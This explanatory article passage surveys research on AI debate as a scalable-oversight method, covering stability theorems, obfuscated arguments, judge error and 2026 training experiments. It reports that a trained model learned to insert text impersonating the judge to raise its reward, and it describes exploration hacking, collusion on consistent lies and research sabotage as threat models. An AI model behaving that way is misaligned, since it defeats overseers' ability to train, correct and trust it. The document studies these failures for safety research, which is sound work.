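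Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q) because he must handle every pattern. The bound on the corrections contributes a factor of 2^(2q), and stating the probability of all the patterns contributes another 2^q. For ten subclaims (q = 10), 2^(3q) is about a billion. The full bound is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The margin η must also be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would outweigh the reward for honesty. Bob's computation is therefore comparable to Alice's only if q is a small fixed number. However, these are upper bounds, and a Bob that needs less computation may exist.

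More seriously, nobody can run this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on the protocol and did not obtain truthful reasoning.

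The construction also lets Bob use Alice's abilities at every step. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work for the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and a reader then asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. He expected the guarantee to fail if Alice were stronger than Bob or very different.

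### What makes an argument stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its subclaims cause an error at most ρ times as large in its conclusion. More exactly, if Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the verdict drawn from his probabilities is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however his errors are linked.

The smallest ρ that works is known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. If each subclaim is given a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 in total, this ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

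In a chain where every step must hold, each step is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q. A majority vote can be much more robust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a social science paper and defends one of the paper's modelling assumptions. The assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to reverse the result, so ρ is about 4 however many papers there are. But if only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, losing any one of them reverses the result, and ρ is 50.

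Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because only the completeness proof relies on stability. If a true claim has only an unstable argument, Bob can divide a large error among the subclaims in amounts so small that Alice earns too little for exposing it, so developers may not get a good answer. The soundness bound still applies to an unstable argument for a false claim, so the protocol does not reward Alice for giving a bad answer.

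This separation breaks down if developers make arguments stable by voting, where Alice backs each claim with several pieces of evidence and the majority decides. Von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The vote is trustworthy only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Five studies that reuse one flawed dataset may look like a stable argument and still all be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol does not check for independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

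### The 2026 correction

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities Bob assigns to a subclaim given the truth values of the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

The two definitions can give different results when Bob's errors are correlated. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and at least six must be true for the main claim to hold. Bob says there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that all ten are false. He is off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, but his verdict is wrong 10% of the time. If his errors were the same size but independent, it would be wrong only about 0.16% of the time. The old definition covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth. It excluded this Bob because he assigns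 the second subclaim a probability of zero if the first is false. An argument could therefore meet the old definition of stability and still be vulnerable to his strategy.

The correction also changed how much stability one can require of an argument. In their 2025 summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted errors to shrink between the subclaims and the main claim, so that believing each subclaim with 90% probability would mean believing the main claim with, for example, 95%. No argument can guarantee this, because a Bob who links his errors believes each subclaim with 90% probability and the main claim with 90% too. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can affect the conclusion at all.

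### Averages and the order of play

Even the corrected theorem is weaker than its predecessors, partly because its soundness guarantee holds only on average over the questions used in training. Alice could be wrong on a small set of questions and lose little reward, and that set might include the ones that matter most.

It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best reply. Bob needs to respond second because his probabilities only have to fool one particular Alice, and he may need new ones if her strategy changes. In the proof, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly at such an equilibrium, where ε is a small bound on both how often she fails the conditions for completeness and how far the players are from their best replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update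 to Alice to approximate this equilibrium in practice.

### Barnes's criticism

Barnes, who with Christiano had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 summary. But she did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading, though the July 2026 version kept it.

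She mainly argued that obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. It is harder to accept long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and she did not think the protocol did this for her original examples. Stability rules out arguments in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

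Irving agreed with her assessment. The summary he wrote with Brown-Cohen had already left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving hoped for more experiments with human participants, and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, objected that the result should be significant news to anyone who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

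Barnes's point about long proofs mostly still holds after the correction. The new definition allows a chain, but it makes ρ equal to q. With ten subclaims per split and five rounds, an honest Alice earns about one millionth of the largest possible reward, which is too little to train on. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. If so, stable arguments may be more common than the 2020 debates suggested.

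### Sampling instead of estimating

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates anything. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers do not imply what she claimed, she loses.
2. Bob computes the sensitivity of her argument from those answers. If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, she loses.
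3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the sensitivity calculation, and the debate continues with it.

After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the human's.

The proof is short. If Alice's main claim is false, reversing all her false answers would give the right conclusion, so her false answers form a sensitive block. Every sensitive block weighs at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each later level, so if Alice lies at the top, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

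Suppose each claim splits into nine subclaims, Alice says that six are true, and the majority decides. Two of the six would have to be false to reverse the result. Each of the six gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ = 3, and Bob picks one of them at random. With five levels, the full argument has 9⁵ = 59,049 end points, but each run needs only one human judgement. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss exposes a lie. One run catches a lie with probability at least 1/243, and 727 runs catch it with 95% confidence.

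| How nine subclaims support each claim | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, all nine true | 1.8 | 1 in 19 | 56 |
| Majority decides, six true | 3 | 1 in 243 | 727 |
| Majority decides, five true | 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 9,361 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | 1 in 59,049 | about 177,000 |

In the bottom row, sampling takes more work than checking every end point once. The protocol saves effort only when arguments have some slack.

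Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantees also hold for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, though they ran no experiments. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim, and lying may make her lose only one run in 243, so developers would have to repeat each debate many times to give her a clear signal.

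Bob also has a much smaller role. He only needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim, and an ordinary program could do the calculation and the sampling. This is how the protocol avoids obfuscation. If Alice claims that a number is prime because none of nine intervals contains a factor, the argument has ρ = 9. If the limit on ρ is 3, she loses immediately, and Bob never has to look for a factor. But she loses even if the number is prime, unless she finds a more robust argument, so Barnes's objection applies to this protocol too.

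### A lower bound

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Their lower bound applies to an argument with d levels in which every split has sensitivity at least ρ. They model Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the entire argument, can question Alice freely and can ask the human-judgement oracle m questions.

If the argument is correct, there is another possible oracle that reverses the conclusion and differs from the real one only at end points the checker is unlikely to query. The checker can distinguish the two oracles only if it queries one of those points, which happens with probability at most m/ρ^d when it makes m queries. To give the right answer with probability 1 − δ in both cases, it needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d queries.

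In the example with ρ = 3 and five levels, 95% reliability therefore takes at least 219 questions. The sampling protocol uses 727, about three times as many. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d, so a better protocol could reduce the number of questions only by a constant factor.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. It therefore applies even to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question but the debaters work through all the end points. The bound also assumes that the question is different at every end point. If it were the same at all of them, a single answer would settle the argument.

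This makes the limits of stable arguments harder to escape. As long as human judgement is a black box, a better protocol cannot fix a long chain of fragile steps, so Alice has to find a different argument for the same claim. Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the bound. Their protocol does not use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and he might exploit the limits of what she can compute. A protocol could also use some knowledge of how human judgement works. They think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE will carry over, but leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

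## Where supporters and critics disagree

### Does debate need a second debater?

In the sampling protocol, Bob has so little to do that an ordinary program could replace him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, set out to remove him altogether. They object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may not be realistic.

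The complaint about truthfulness is only partly fair. The theorems show that an honest strategy wins without assuming that one debater is honest, but training still has to produce a debater that plays that strategy. The complaint about equal abilities is harder to answer, since Irving himself expects the guarantee of prover-estimator debate to fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

However, a judge with only one AI system cannot efficiently check every computation that uses human judgement. According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in 2025. If the human answers follow no pattern and one wrong answer would change the result, the judge has to check every answer, as in the earlier example of a million questions.

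Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. One is a computation that tolerates errors, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human answers are wrong. Their protocol works roughly like this:

1. Alice records every question that the computation puts to a person, with the answer. She sends the judge a checksum, a short summary that commits her to this record.
2. She proves to the judge that the recorded answers lead to her result. The proof requires the judge to read only a few entries.
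3. The judge puts those few questions to people and compares the answers with hers. Alice must also prove that these were the right questions, because later ones may depend on earlier answers.

The spot checks will probably catch Alice if she has lied about more than a share ε of the answers, and if she has lied about fewer, her result is still correct. If ε is 1%, 300 random checks find a false answer about 95% of the time, however long the computation is.

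The other exception is human judgement that behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so checking one random point usually exposes a false one. A standard construction turns any database into such a polynomial, but the check uses points between the actual entries, and nobody knows how to turn those points into questions for a person.

Tolerance of errors is a stricter condition than stability. If a computation tolerates a share ε of wrong answers, every sensitive block contains more than that share, so equal weights on all the answers give a ρ of at most 1/ε. But a low ρ does not guarantee tolerance of errors. If a conclusion depends on only one of a thousand answers, ρ is 1, but an error in that answer can reverse the conclusion.

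The difference can be large. In the earlier five-level argument, six of nine subclaims are true at every split and the majority decides, so reversing 32 of the 59,049 end points is enough to reverse the conclusion. Ignoring constant factors, the protocol of Chen and colleagues would need about 1,900 human judgements, and the sampling protocol would need 243. If all nine subclaims were true at every split, each protocol would need about 19.

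Both approaches exclude fragile computations, where the second debater in doubly-efficient debate still helps. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more tolerant by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with voting on evidence, these methods cannot remove a bias that everyone shares.

### What if the judge is wrong?

Irving and colleagues raised the problem of shared bias in 2018. They pointed to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior beliefs instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They reasoned from the PSPACE theorem that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they did not know whether people are above that level.

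Some evidence suggests that experiments have made human judges look better than they are. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding. They found that the human judges knew things the models did not, and this advantage, which shrinks as models improve, probably contributed to the good results.

Irving's group at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may then rewrite the judge's answers to any questions he likes, up to the same share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every pattern of errors of that size. A frozen copy of Bob decides which answers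 to reject, so he cannot change his choices during the debate. The judge tests the copy on random questions to make sure it does not reject too many.

The difficulty is defining "all questions". People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. A reader pointed out the opposite danger. Any one debate involves only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to rewrite every answer that matters and defeat an honest Alice.

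The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. That method would choose ε to keep the system useful, and the chosen value may be well below the rate at which people are wrong.

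Irving has called judge error "a big issue" for debate. He divides the case for debate's safety into two parts. First, the full argument, with every branch explored, must give safe answers despite small errors. Second, debate training must reproduce one of those answers. Systematic human bias can make the first part fail, in which case even a perfect debate protocol would not help.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how wrong verdicts affect learning. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides. For each question in a series, Alice gives an answer, the two sides debate and the judge returns a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone.

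Let d be the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when the judge is perfect. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, for some problems every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes. A randomised strategy keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd on any problem.

Errors do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k errors. Suppose d is 10 and the judge gets 100 verdicts wrong in 10,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters could make about 1,000 mistakes (10%), compared with about 140 (1.4%) in ordinary online learning.

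One of their examples helps explain why. Every question has the same yes-or-no answer, which the debaters do not know. Each question has four possible debates. Three lead a careful judge to the right verdict and one misleads the judge, but the debaters cannot tell which is which. With a judge who never errs, three-quarters of randomly chosen debates end in the right verdict, and the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average before they learn the answer. If the judge also errs in a random third of the debates, only 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the verdicts are right. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin flips, and k wrong verdicts lead to about 1.5k mistakes.

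These are worst-case results, which assume that the judge's errors occur where they do the most damage. Real judges' errors may do less harm. But the theorems also assume that the debaters cooperate to find the truth, and opposed debaters have a reason to seek out questions that the judge gets wrong.

### Will training find the honest strategy?

Even with a reliable judge, training might not settle on honesty. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this.

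Lechner and colleagues identified a problem with making winning the goal. Against a perfect Alice, Bob loses every debate whatever he does, so all his strategies are equally good when judged by worst-case losses. In one example, Bob simply confirms Alice's first guess. A quarter of the time that guess is wrong, and she repeats it forever. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that a debater could have avoided, a measure called regret. The number of wrong answers Alice gives can never exceed the two debaters' combined regret. In the same example, switching to regret cuts the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

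Minimising regret does not always solve the problem. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. One question has an unknown answer that a single verdict would reveal. The other questions have a known answer, but Alice must choose between two statements to defend it and cannot tell which one Bob can refute. She must expect to lose half of those debates, so she can meet the worst-case standard and still keep getting the first question wrong. The example shows only that this can happen, because an opposed Alice who remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and learn the answer.

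Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. However, Irving and colleagues made debate a contest because they feared that debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. The cooperating debaters in the theorems share the goal of answering correctly, but developers cannot directly reward that goal in training when nobody knows the correct answers.

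Two 2026 experiments tested parts of this with language models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested, without any training, whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic. They scored the judge's decisions using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions.

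| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

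Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds. This matters because, in the theory, debate gains its power from many turns. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that models' accuracy collapses after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train the debaters. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge assessed Alice's solution without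 any criticism from Bob. A third version replaced the judge with an answer checker to show how much the model could learn from correct rewards.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. It made a larger difference later in training. Alone with the judge, Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and her accuracy declined while her reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues also matched debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training and saw no clear cycling, which is some evidence against the worry about cycling raised in 2018.

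These results depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without this limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also note that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that critics won with spurious objections even as solutions became more accurate.

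In a separate test, researchers trained Bob, one of the debaters, using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made slow progress in persuading the judge. This weakens the central claim that exposing a lie is easier than telling one, at least for this judge. The theorems don't address this difficulty because they assume the judge gets the final check right.

At least on these tasks, the experiments support the theory's assumptions that a critic can give a weaker judge useful information and that evenly matched debaters can reach fairly stable play. But neither experiment had the debaters split an argument into ever smaller claims, write out every step or face cross-examination. In Kenton and colleagues' version, finding one false step does not settle the debate, because the judge rules on the final answer and may have to work it out alone. Neither experiment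 was designed to test obfuscated arguments, and neither used human judges or questions without a known answer.

### Would honest debaters make a system safe?

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their case rests on four claims.

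| Claim | What the debate theorems contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to the best play for both debaters | Proof that suitable debaters of limited size exist | Evidence that training finds them |
| With such play, the system is rarely wrong | Proof for stable arguments, if human judgement is reliable | Evidence that real tasks have stable arguments and that judges are good enough |
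| The error rate stays low in use | Nothing | Continued training on the system's actual work |
| The setting can tolerate that error rate | Nothing | Limits on what the system can do |

For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. One possible test is to keep training one debater, Bob, while leaving the other, Alice, unchanged. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have several such ideas but no reliable method, which they call a major gap.

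The theorems give the second claim the most support, but they cover only half of it. They show that debate can reproduce the result of a full argument with every branch explored, but not that the full argument would reach the truth. Some research judgements come from long experience and may be hard to defend step by step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, so it may not work on research tasks that are hard to check.

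The last two claims depend on how the developer uses the system. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The developer keeps using debate to judge the agent's actions and retrains the agent on the results. The argument works only if a small number of errors cannot cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines.

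A debater can also mislead while giving correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with accurate claims and still disclose information that nobody wanted disclosed.

### Debate as one research bet among several

At Resolution, Irving now treats debate as one part of a wider research programme. The organisation's first research areas are scalable oversight, complexity theory, learning theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the personas that models adopt. In the interview Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026, Irving said that no current method of scalable oversight has been proven to work for superintelligent models, even in a simplified setting. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The corrected prover-estimator theorem and the sampling protocol came out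 after the interview, but neither gives a way to confirm true claims that have only unstable arguments.

The founders of Resolution also wrote that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. They hope that learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training does reach.
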